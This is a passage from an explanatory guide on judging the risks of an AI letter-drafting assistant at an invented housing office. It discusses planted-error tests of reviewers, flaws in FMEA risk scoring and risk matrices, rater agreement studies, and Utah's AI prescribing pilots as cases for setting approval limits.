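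Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Those errors are easier to catch because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and the doctor who dictated the note knows what the word should be. A caseworker checking a fluent draft about a rule that changed last month has no nonsensical words to notice and no first-hand knowledge of what the draft should say.

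In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Because all six saw the same error, the 83 per cent catch rate shows that most physicians notice a splint that isn't there, but very little about how often they would catch a wrong dose.

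The number of edits reviewers make does not show what share of errors they catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them, but an edited draft can still contain errors. A caseworker, for example, can soften the opening of every letter and miss the wrong income limit in the third paragraph. Reviewers also differ in how often they edit. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors, 41 per cent of those using AI note-takers said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

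### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The housing office can run a similar experiment in its own workflow.

1. Take correct drafts and put one realistic error in each. The errors the assistant has actually made are the best models, so the office replaces current rules with last quarter's.
2. Mix the altered drafts into ordinary work. Sixty among a month's 10,000 raise the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so caseworkers have no reason to become unusually alert.
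3. Have the software hold every altered letter after the caseworker presses "send", and give the tenant a correct one.
4. Count an error as caught only if the final letter is right. If the caseworker rewrites the sentence and keeps the old limit, she has missed it.
5. Record false alarms as well, meaning correct drafts that a caseworker made wrong.

Staff should know beforehand that such tests happen, but not when, and managers should keep the results out of appraisals. Otherwise caseworkers will put their effort into spotting the planted errors. The office should also spread the 60 errors across many caseworkers and several rules, because 60 copies of one error would provide little more evidence than a single copy.

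In the invented results, caseworkers catch 36 of the 60, or 60 per cent. About 200 drafts a month apply an out-of-date rule, so

200 × (1 − 0.60) = 80

wrong letters a month go out. Both numbers behind this are uncertain. The exact interval for the catch rate runs from about 47 to 72 per cent, and combining it with the interval for the 200 drafts gives a range of roughly 40 to 150 letters.

The office could instead have an expert recheck a random sample of letters that have already gone out. This measures the final error rate directly and needs no deception. But if 80 letters in 10,000 are wrong, a sample of 600 would contain only about five wrong letters, too few for a precise estimate. The recheck is still useful as a check on the planted-error test, since planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

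The 60 per cent figure applies only to out-of-date rules. To estimate how often omissions are caught, the reviewers need a separate test in which they deliberately delete an item from each draft.

### Catching more of the errors

The obvious remedy is to add a second reader, but this helps less when some errors are hard for everybody. If two caseworkers each miss 40 per cent of errors independently, both will miss 16 per cent, and the 80 wrong letters fall to 32. Suppose instead that caseworkers catch 90 per cent of errors about well-known rules and 30 per cent of errors about obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. One reader still catches 60 per cent overall, but two readers together miss 25 per cent, which leaves 50 wrong letters.

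The physicians' results allow a similar calculation. At least 13 of 20 missed each faulty draft, so two physicians picked at random would both miss it at least 41 per cent of the time:

(13 × 12) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.41

That assumes the second physician reads as carefully as the first. Each reader may leave the checking to the other, a danger that also ranked near the top in Nair and colleagues' study of radiotherapy planning. Hiding the first reader's name and edits should help. The other objection is the time a second reading takes. In a simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, a second reading of 10,000 letters a month would take 750 hours, so the office might reserve it for letters that reduce or end support.

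Automated checks aren't affected by fatigue, but they vary widely in what they can find. A simple script can compare each amount and date in the draft with a table of current values. If the table is right, the script would catch every old income limit, but it would miss any exception written out in words.

An AI checker can also read those words, but it makes more mistakes. When Chen and colleagues gave their checker up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies, it found 59 of the 102 errors the physician had identified, nearly twice as many as it found without them. More than half of its labels still didn't match the physician's. Using past replies would also be risky at the housing office, because old letters contain old rules. The checker might approve an out-of-date draft because it matches those letters, or flag a correct one because it doesn't.

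With forced source-checking, the caseworker sees the current rule before the draft appears and must enter the income limit and whether the tenant is under it. She can then compare her own answer with the letter, which should make it harder to accept the assistant's answer by default. The rule has to come from the policy officer's dated record, not the assistant's folder. A hurried caseworker may still learn to copy the number without thinking.

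The argument for source-checking is good, but the office should test it before relying on it. It can randomly assign caseworkers to work as they do now or with one of the three controls, and plant 60 errors in each group's cases. If one group catches 60 per cent and another catches 80, the difference has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 36 points, so a test of this size can detect a large improvement but can't reliably distinguish 60 per cent from 70. For caseworkers with an automated check, the planted errors should include both ones the check finds and ones it misses, because caseworkers may read less closely when the screen shows no warnings.

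The office should repeat the test whenever the assistant improves. Suppose cleaning up the folder cuts the number of out-of-date drafts from 200 to 100 a month. Caseworkers would then see errors half as often and might come to expect none. If their catch rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, 80 wrong letters would go out each month, the same number as before.

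## Ranking the failures, and how far the ranking can be trusted

The housing office can't fix every failure on its list before launch, so it has to decide which to work on first. The usual method is to start with the highest risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three ratings. Suppose two of the office's failures get these invented ratings on the usual ten-point scales:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
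|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter uses the old income limit, and the tenant loses her home | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The letter asks for a payslip the tenant has already sent, and her support is late | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

An eviction and a late payment have the same RPN. A team that acted only on RPNs above 125, the threshold used in the two radiotherapy studies described earlier, would do nothing about either failure.

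### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes an occurrence scale on which 5 meant once in six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. The three steps from 5 to 8 multiply the frequency by six, and the single step from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about eight.

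Any rising series of numbers would put the severity levels in the same order. If the office labelled its ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, the eviction would score 256 × 2 × 5 = 2,560 and the late payment 4 × 6 × 5 = 120. The two would no longer tie, even though the failures themselves are unchanged.

Shebl and colleagues also summarise several faults that Bowles identified in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values, so 88 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. The three highest values are 1,000, 900 and 810. Many dissimilar failures therefore share a score. An RPN of 90, for example, can come from 21 combinations, with severity as low as 1 or as high as 10.

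A one-point change also has very different effects in different rows. Raising the eviction's severity from 9 to 10 adds 10 to its RPN, while raising the late payment's severity from 3 to 4 adds 30, three times as much, even though the late payment is the milder failure.

### Risk matrices have a related problem

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of the RPN. This is a grid of likelihood against severity, with a colour or priority in each cell. It avoids some of the RPN's odd arithmetic, but it sorts failures into broad bands, and the placement of the band edges can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

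Suppose a matrix labels 1 to 10 affected letters a month "rare" and 11 to 100 "occasional", and labels a loss of £11 to £100 per tenant "moderate". A rare failure that costs ten tenants £100 each, or £1,000 in total, would rank below an occasional failure that costs 11 tenants £11 each, or £121 in total. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with fuel leaks. The "occasional, moderate" cell also covers a failure that costs 100 tenants £100 each, or £10,000 in total. The matrix would therefore rank this failure the same as the £121 one, though it does about 80 times as much harm, a fault known as range compression.

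In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the risk analyst Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when the more likely failures are also the more serious ones. But he writes that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the serious failures are the rare ones, and he suspects that this pattern is common. The pattern is plausible for the housing office, where clumsy phrases should be far more common than evictions.

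People still recommend risk matrices despite these faults. A review in the oil industry magazine JPT found 30 papers published since 2000 that promoted them as best practice and showed one in use. Besides range compression, the review lists centring bias as a known deficiency, where people avoid the ends of a scale and crowd their ratings into the middle.

### Severity first

The simplest alternative is to sort the worksheet by severity and use occurrence and detection only to break ties. The eviction then comes before the late payment. This requires only a severity scale that the reviewers accept, and a disastrous failure can't rank below a milder one just because the milder one is more common.

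Ranking by severity first gives likelihood hardly any weight. A letter that might contribute to a death once in a century would come before a mistake that delays hundreds of payments a year. Whoever imagines the worst outcome can also push a row up the list, so the method works best when each row describes one specific chain of events. It is good for choosing which rows to examine closely, but not for deciding how to spend a whole budget.

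### The car industry's Action Priority table

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with **Action Priority** (AP). A team looks up its three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. Barsalou (2022) prints the whole table as a grid in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. Under AP, the eviction is Medium priority and the late payment is Low.

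According to VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides on the draft handbook, the team must respond to a High by improving the controls or writing down why the current ones are adequate. It should do the same for a Medium and may do nothing for a Low. The slides also recommend that managers look at every High or Medium row with a severity of 9 or 10, and stress that the levels rank the need for action rather than the size of the risk.

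The AP table can give a very different priority from the RPN. Severity 9, occurrence 6 and detection 1 give an RPN of only 54 but a High priority, while severity 3, occurrence 7 and detection 10 give an RPN of 210 but a Low priority. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to see whether AP would also save work. About 5,100 had an RPN of 100 or more, and slightly more had a High or Medium priority, so a team that acted on both levels would handle about as many rows as with an RPN cutoff of 100, though not the same ones. Only 3,199 had a High priority. The simulation used each rating equally often, unlike a real worksheet, so these proportions are a rough guide at best.

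A one-point change in a rating can also change a failure's AP. If the office rated detection of the old income limit at 4 instead of 5, the eviction would drop from Medium to Low, the same priority as the late payment. With an occurrence of 1, every failure is Low, however severe. A team that overestimates its checkers or its technology can therefore end up rating a grave failure Low.

The severity scale behind the table is also about cars. On the slides, 10 is a threat to safety, 9 is a breach of regulations, 8 is the loss of an essential vehicle function and 6 is the loss of a convenience. The office could borrow the idea of a lookup table, but it would have to fill in the cells for its own scale. It should do that before it knows which cells its failures will fall into.

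### Expected harm in natural units

The office can drop the ratings altogether and estimate how many people each failure will hurt. About 80 letters a month reach tenants with an out-of-date rule. Suppose one in 800 of these ends in an eviction:

80 × 12 / 800 = 1.2 evictions a year

Suppose also that 50 drafts a month ask for a payslip the tenant has already sent, that caseworkers catch 60 per cent of them, and that each one they miss delays a payment:

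50 × (1 − 0.60) × 12 = 240 late payments a year

The office can now discuss how much worse an eviction is than a late payment. The late payments do more harm in total only if an eviction is less than 200 times as bad. Most people would probably put the eviction first, and anyone who disagrees can say which number they dispute. The same judgement was hidden in the RPN, which counted the eviction as three times as bad as a late payment and one third as frequent.

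This method needs measured rates of failure and detection, which the office has for out-of-date rules. It also needs the chance that each wrong letter leads to the harm, which is often a guess. If the true figure were one in 80, the office would be causing 12 evictions a year. A rare failure that never appeared in testing is even harder to rank, because the estimate could be anything from zero to the upper bound. Totals can also hide who is harmed, for example when most of the late payments fall on tenants who write in other languages.

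Shebl and colleagues object that collecting objective data for every failure would be impractical and expensive, and would remove the simplicity that makes FMEA attractive. They are right, but the office could still collect such data for the ten or so rows that matter most, and a cruder method is good enough to choose those rows.

### Expected cost with fixed limits

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to weigh failures against the cost of preventing them. They divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, and those that people can only put in order of severity, such as a serious clinical error. For each request, the expected cost is

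running cost + retries + human review + Σ pₖ × Lₖ

Here *pₖ* is the probability of a priced failure *k*, and *Lₖ* is the loss it causes. The sum excludes severe harms, because adding a severity score to an amount of money gives a number with no meaningful unit. Instead, each severe harm has a maximum allowed probability, and a system that exceeds any of these limits fails the review, however cheap or useful it is.

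If a late payment costs the office £20 in extra work and compensation, the payslip failure costs 240 × £20 = £4,800 a year. The office might decide to accept at most one avoidable eviction in ten years. Its estimate of 1.2 a year is 12 times that, so it deals with the old income limit first and spends on the payslip problem only what the saving justifies.

The office can also measure whether it is meeting the limit. If we still assume that one wrong letter in 800 ends in an eviction, the limit allows at most about seven letters a month to go out with an old rule. By the rule of three, the office would need to check about 4,500 sent letters and find no old rules in them to be reasonably confident that it is within the limit.

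It is hard to decide which harms should be given a monetary value. Once the office values a late payment at £20, a large enough saving elsewhere can justify any number of late payments, and the £20 may not account for a tenant's fear of losing her home. A limit can also be so strict that no test could confirm the system meets it, or so loose that it never affects the decision. Abbas and colleagues report no results from real deployments of their framework, so nobody yet knows whether organisations that use it make better choices.

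| Method | Old limit, home lost | Repeated request, late payment | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 90 | 90 | Neither |
| Severity first | 9 | 3 | Old limit |
| Action Priority | Medium | Low | Old limit |
| Expected harm | 1.2 evictions a year | 240 late payments a year | Old limit, if an eviction is more than 200 times as bad |
| Expected cost with limits | 12 times the limit | £4,800 a year | Old limit |

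The alternatives mostly agree here because the example is easy. All of them still rely on people's judgement, so it matters whether another team would have given the same ratings.

### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Shebl tested this directly in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010). Two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing at the wrong dose. Each team had seven members, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams were facilitated in the same way and used the same ground rules and ten-point scales.

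The teams drew similar maps of the process, from the decision to start the drug to the decision to stop. Each then listed 50 failures, but only 17 were common to both lists. Shebl reports this as 17 per cent of the combined 100, which makes the overlap look smaller than it was, since each team found about a third of what the other did. It is still small. The overlap method applied earlier to the physicists' list would put the total at about

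50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

and the teams together would have missed more than 60 failures.

None of the 17 shared failures had the same RPN in both analyses.

| Shared failure | RPN, team one | RPN, team two |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| The drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| A doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| A nurse gives the drug at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |

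Team two's scores for the shared failures added up to almost four times team one's. The teams also ranked the failures differently, and without that the gap in totals would have done little harm. The rank correlation between the published scores is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and with 17 failures that could easily be chance. No failure was in both teams' top five.

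Much of the disagreement between the two teams came from their detection scores. Across all the failures, team two's total was 3.2 times team one's, but only 1.7 times when Shebl left those scores out. People seem to find it particularly hard to guess how often colleagues will notice a mistake, which is a good reason to measure how often they do.

Who was on each team probably mattered too. Team two had four pharmacists and put two pharmacy reviews on its map, while team one had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Two teams are too few to estimate how much analyses usually vary, but they do show that careful teams can produce very different worksheets.

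### Comparing the results with other evidence

Even when teams disagree, one of them may be right, so Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' results with other evidence. A researcher watched staff prescribe, prepare and give the drugs, and found the same main steps the teams had mapped. The researchers also asked 56 other professionals to comment, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had missed checks for allergies and for the patient's weight and age.

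The trust's incident database held 22 relevant reports from three years. The teams had listed the kinds of failure described in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were about omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had included in its worksheet. This is the most damaging result in the study because it doesn't depend on anyone's scores, and no ranking method can correct for a failure that was never listed.

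The evidence against the scores themselves is weaker. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. But hospital staff report only a small fraction of errors (1 per cent of prescribing errors in a study that Shebl and colleagues cite), so the teams' higher figures could be closer to the truth. The teams also mostly gave severities of 5 to 7 where the reports described minor harm or none. This may be because the reporters knew how each incident had ended, while the teams may have assumed the worst.

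Shebl and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't rely on FMEA alone to set priorities, and that teams don't need to give possible failures numerical scores. They think it is useful for people from different professions to map a process together and discuss what goes wrong in it. The evidence supports these conclusions fairly well, since the maps agreed with each other and with the observed work, but the scores didn't agree with each other or with the incident reports.

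### A more favourable result from Geneva

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to AI-written hospital discharge summaries. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently assessed 36 summaries that an open model had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

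They did this in two rounds, and agreement improved in the second. By then, agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures a summary contained, and good on how severe and how detectable those failures were. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100.

The Geneva reviewers had an easier task than Shebl's teams, so their results don't contradict hers. Shebl's teams had to imagine what might go wrong and decide what to call it, while the Geneva reviewers had finished texts and a fixed list to mark them against. Reviewers of AI outputs can have the same advantages once they have real drafts, which is one reason to score after testing. But the Geneva summaries covered only four patients, with about nine summaries each, so reviewers may have met the same difficulties repeatedly, and their agreement may not carry over to another patient's records.

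Reviewers may also come to agree more with practice without their scores being right. Suppose the housing office trains its reviewers to rate every clumsy phrase as a 1. They will soon agree, but they will all give the wrong score to a clumsy phrase that leads a tenant not to send her evidence. Similarly, most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, yet they missed most of the faulty ones.

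Agreement still matters, because if reviewers contradict each other, at least some of them must be wrong. But checking whether shared scores are correct requires comparing them with evidence from outside the group. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) measured agreement between raters using a scoring tool for AI-written clinical summaries, and also tested the tool in other ways, including a comparison of high-quality and low-quality summaries. The housing office could compare detection ratings with the results of its planted-error test, and ask tenants who have received wrong letters what happened next.

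### Why a high agreement figure may mean little

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders checked summaries of the same 30 discharge letters, answering 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content for each summary. Their agreement was 0.945 out of a possible 1 when measured by intraclass correlation, but Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was only 0.221 for the content questions.

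Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose two of the housing office's reviewers each flag 5 per cent of drafts as wrong and agree on 92 per cent of all drafts. They would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so κ is about 0.16. Despite the high overall agreement, each reviewer flags only one in five of the drafts that the other flags.

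In the Flemish study, nearly everybody answered "yes" to most of the layout questions, such as whether a section was present. Deschepper explains that these easy questions raised the intraclass correlation, but that such lopsided answers can also push kappa down, so neither figure is enough by itself. For a failure-mode review, agreement about the errors matters more than overall agreement, and agreement was much lower when clinicians answered "no".

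Clinicians agreed least on medication, where the summaries also had the most invented content. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. The prompt asked for "temporary medication", and clinicians disagreed about what that included. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the summary described it as "unchanged". Some clinicians counted that as invented and others didn't. More training in scoring wouldn't settle such a case unless somebody first decided what the summary should say. The housing office has decided this for its letters by listing their required content.

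### Practices that help

Reviewers should rate each row alone before they discuss it, because otherwise the most senior or confident person may set the rating for everyone. They should do this during the meeting, because when one of Shebl's teams chose to score at home between meetings, only two of its seven members sent in any scores. After rating, the group can focus on the rows where ratings differ by two levels or more, and record the range as well as the agreed figure. If a row is rated 2, 2 and 5, one person may know something the others don't.

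Anchored scales tie each level to something that people can count or recognise. Shebl's teams had a written description for every level and still disagreed, so general wording isn't enough. The office already has examples for severity. For the other two ratings it could use five levels, since Shebl suspects that ten leave more room for disagreement:

| Level | Occurrence: faulty drafts a month | Detection: share of planted errors that staff miss |
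|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under 5% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 5% to 19% |
| 3 | 10 to 99 | 20% to 49% |
| 4 | 100 to 999 | 50% to 79% |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | 80% or more |

Drafts with an out-of-date rule get a 4 for occurrence because there are about 200 a month, and a 3 for detection because caseworkers miss 40 per cent of them. The measured figures should stay on the worksheet beside the levels, since 100 and 999 drafts a month both count as a 4.

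The reviewers can also test how stable the ranking is by moving each rating up and down one level and seeing which failures stay near the top. If two failures keep changing places, the office should treat them as equal and fix the cheaper one first, or collect more data. A second team could also analyse one part of the process from scratch. If its worst five failures are all different from the first team's, the ranking depends mostly on who did the analysis, and the office should combine the two lists before it spends any money.

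Nobody should have a target for lowering the scores. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams can come to care more about the number than about the patient. At the housing office, a manager could remind caseworkers to check income limits, change the detection rating from 5 to 4 on the ten-point scale, and cut the eviction's RPN from 90 to 72 without preventing any evictions. The rating should change only after caseworkers catch more of the planted errors in a new round of testing.

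## Making the approval decision

The housing office can use a ranked worksheet to choose which failures to work on first, but someone still has to decide whether caseworkers may use the assistant. For each serious failure, that person needs a limit, evidence that the system stays within it, and a plain description of the harm that could still happen.

### Setting limits before the results are in

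People who have spent months on a system tend to find its results acceptable, so the approver should write down the limits before the final test, with an exact measure and a number for each.

Two pilots in Utah show why. The state can temporarily exempt companies from some of its rules so that they can try out AI. In one pilot, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but its section on case reviews sets no pass marks. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician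 asked for more information instead of approving, a second reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The other pilot, for acne treatment, requires 95 per cent agreement before it can expand. The renewal pilot would fail that test on the 91 per cent figure and pass it on the 97 per cent figure. The tasks differ, so this is only an illustration, but an approver who hadn't chosen the measure beforehand could pick whichever figure gave the answer she wanted. The 97 per cent figure is also more generous, because the second physician saw only the cases the first hadn't approved, so that review could raise the figure but not lower it.

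In this invented example, the housing office sets a limit of 40 letters a month that reach tenants with an out-of-date rule. If one such letter in 800 ends in an eviction, as the office assumed when it ranked its failures, 40 a month would cause 0.6 evictions a year. That is six times the stricter limit the office considered, which was one avoidable eviction in ten years. So the office adds a later control, in which a caseworker phones each tenant whose support is about to lapse after a letter about the income limit. To meet both limits, the calls would have to prevent five in six of these evictions, and the office has not yet measured whether they do.

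### Thresholds, human practice and benefits

A fixed threshold is easy to check and hard to loosen afterwards, but the number may be poorly justified. If two physicians reviewing the same cases agree only 90 per cent of the time, a third would probably miss a 95 per cent agreement target. An AI's failure to meet that target would then be weak evidence that it is worse than a person.

Comparing the system with current human practice avoids that problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach to whether Doctronic's AI should need access to a patient's health record, comparing the advantages of access with the information routinely available to people who renew prescriptions. A condition that few human prescribers meet may still be a good idea, but the approver should know that it holds the AI to a higher standard than human prescribers.

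The housing office can't make this comparison yet, because it has never measured how often caseworkers' own letters contain old rules. It would need to mark a random sample of letters written without the assistant, using the same answer key. An assistant that leads to 20 such letters a month is an improvement if caseworkers working alone send out 60, but it is worse than current practice if they send out five. Even if the totals are equal, the errors can differ in scale, because a caseworker's slip usually affects one tenant, while one old document in the assistant's folder can affect hundreds. Current practice may also be too poor to serve as a standard.

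Weighing benefits against risks includes considering what the organisation would lose by refusing approval. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If AI renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, that benefit would outweigh a few harmless mistakes. But the figures come from someone who sells the product, and the pilot hasn't measured how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medication. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, as at the housing office, where most tenants might get their letters sooner while a few lose their support.

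Using all three makes sense, for different purposes. Fixed limits suit severe harms, as in Abbas and colleagues' framework. The human comparison suits common, milder mistakes, which no office avoids completely. The benefits then determine whether a system that meets its limits is worth using.

### Who should decide

The approver should have the power to refuse approval and should answer for what happens to the people affected. At the housing office, this could be the head of housing services. The project manager would be a poor choice if her performance appraisal depends on launching on time. Raji and colleagues advise identifying the decision makers early, because audit results can be ambiguous and someone has to act on them.

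Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can examine training data and earlier versions of a model, while outsiders often see only its outputs. But outside experts are less affected by the organisation's concerns. Doctronic, for example, used its own physicians for the agreement rate it reported. They may have judged every case fairly, but Utah's AI office has since started an independent review.

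In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare in-house, shared and outsourced audit teams at companies that build the most advanced models. They see advantages in a mixture, in which an internal head of audit reports directly to the board and brings in outside specialists. The internal staff can handle the most sensitive information, and the outsiders add credibility. They base this argument on auditing practice and did not test which arrangement finds more faults.

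The housing office can divide the work in a similar way. The contractor and the policy officer explain how the assistant works and suggest where it might fail. Someone from another department then draws the sample, has it marked and reports directly to the head of housing services. The project team can correct factual mistakes in the report but can't remove a finding.

### Evidence and dissent

Each worksheet row for a serious failure should cite the test that supports it, with the test's date and the version of the system tested. If the control is that a caseworker reads every draft, the row should include evidence of how well this works, such as "caseworkers caught 36 of 60 planted errors." Any control that nobody has tested should be marked as untested.

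The evidence also has to be relevant to the failure being reviewed. By April 2026, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the renewal pilot, but News From The States also quotes a finding that outside testers had identified "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". Physicians were still approving every renewal then, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence about what a determined patient could get from the system once it issues renewals without a physician's prior approval.

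That month, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Officials declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They also objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting.

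The officials' main reason is a good answer for patients in the first phase but a much weaker one for later phases, when the AI will issue renewals before any physician sees them. The officials also said that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that they could change or cancel the pilot. The AI office has since formed a joint working group with the board.

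An approver can avoid some of this conflict by asking for objections before deciding. The record should include each objection in the objector's own words, the approver's answer, and a result that would show the objector was right. At the housing office, the charity's adviser might object that 40 letters a month is too many when nobody knows how many such letters caseworkers send out on their own. The head of housing services could approve the system anyway, but commit to counting the caseworkers' letters by a fixed date and lowering the limit if they send fewer.

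### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits | At the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets every limit for the whole intended use, even at the cautious end of the estimates | The assistant drafts all 10,000 letters |
| Approve with limits | It meets them for a smaller or more closely checked use | It drafts some of the letters |
| Send back | A specific fix or test could change the answer | The original version, which let about 80 out-of-date letters a month reach tenants |
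| Refuse | No realistic control would be enough, or the benefit doesn't justify the risk | A feature that searches every tenant's file, which letter-writing doesn't require |

A limit on use has to suit the failure. Halving the number of drafts halves the number of wrong letters, but each tenant who gets a letter from the assistant still faces the same risk. That risk can be acceptable when the error is an out-of-date income limit, which a phone call may correct. A letter that reveals a tenant's new address to a violent partner would be unacceptable, so the office has to block that failure however few letters the assistant drafts.

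When an approver sends a system back, she should list what would change her mind, or the team may improve something else. A refusal also needs written reasons, so that another department doesn't propose the same system a year later. Refusing a system is also much easier before staff depend on it.

### The housing office approves half the letters

The project team adds a date check, which stops the software from using a rule that was not in force on the date of the decision. Reviewers draw 600 new enquiries and find three drafts with an out-of-date rule, or 0.5 per cent. Caseworkers caught 60 per cent of planted errors of this kind, so in a month of 10,000 drafts

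10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

out-of-date letters would reach tenants. This is half the limit, but it rests on only three failures. The exact 95 per cent interval for three in 600 extends up to 1.45 per cent, and the interval for the catch rate extends down to 46.5 per cent.

| Out-of-date letters reaching tenants each month | 10,000 drafts | 5,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates as measured | 20 | 10 |
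| 1.45% of drafts out of date, 60% caught | 58 | 29 |
| 1.45% of drafts out of date, 46.5% caught | 78 | 39 |

At full volume, the office can't rule out breaking its limit. At half volume, even the worst figure is below 40, so the head of housing services approves 5,000 drafts a month, and caseworkers write the other letters as before. The bottom row is deliberately strict, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. The decision doesn't depend on that row, since 58 is already over the limit.

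The catch rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. The office measured it before the date check was in place, when out-of-date drafts were four times as common, and caseworkers who see fewer errors may look less closely. Half volume gives some protection because the assistant would produce about 25 out-of-date drafts a month, which is within the limit even if caseworkers catch none. At full volume it would produce about 50. The approval should still require a new planted-error test in the first month.

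The office should choose the 5,000 enquiries at random. If caseworkers give the assistant only the difficult ones, the 0.5 per cent figure no longer applies. A random split also lets the office compare the assistant's letters with letters that caseworkers write alone, which would answer the adviser's objection.

The statement of residual risk should be clear to someone who has never seen the worksheet:

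About ten letters a month will probably give a tenant an out-of-date rule, but as many as 39 could. If one in 800 of these letters ends in an eviction, we would expect about one eviction every seven years, or one in less than two years if the number of letters is 39. The phone calls should reduce this risk, but we don't yet know by how much.

These calculations cover one row. The office also needs separate limits for missing appeal deadlines and for the gap between languages, and it can approve only what the strictest limit allows. Moving to full volume would also take much more evidence. If both measured rates stayed the same and the office kept using the strict calculation in the bottom row, it would have to check about 4,800 drafts. Improving the assistant or the checking again might be cheaper than checking that many.

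### Utah's staged approval for acne treatment

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
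| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot also limits the errors the AI can make. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults and that the pilot excludes severe acne.

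Staging is sensible because physicians can stop mistakes while there is least evidence about the system. But the targets are less demanding than they sound. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the exact confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the true rate of such events. With 500 patients, the bound would be 0.6 per cent. Serious harm from a skin cream is probably much rarer than that, so these targets could expose a very bad system but couldn't distinguish a slightly dangerous one from a good one.

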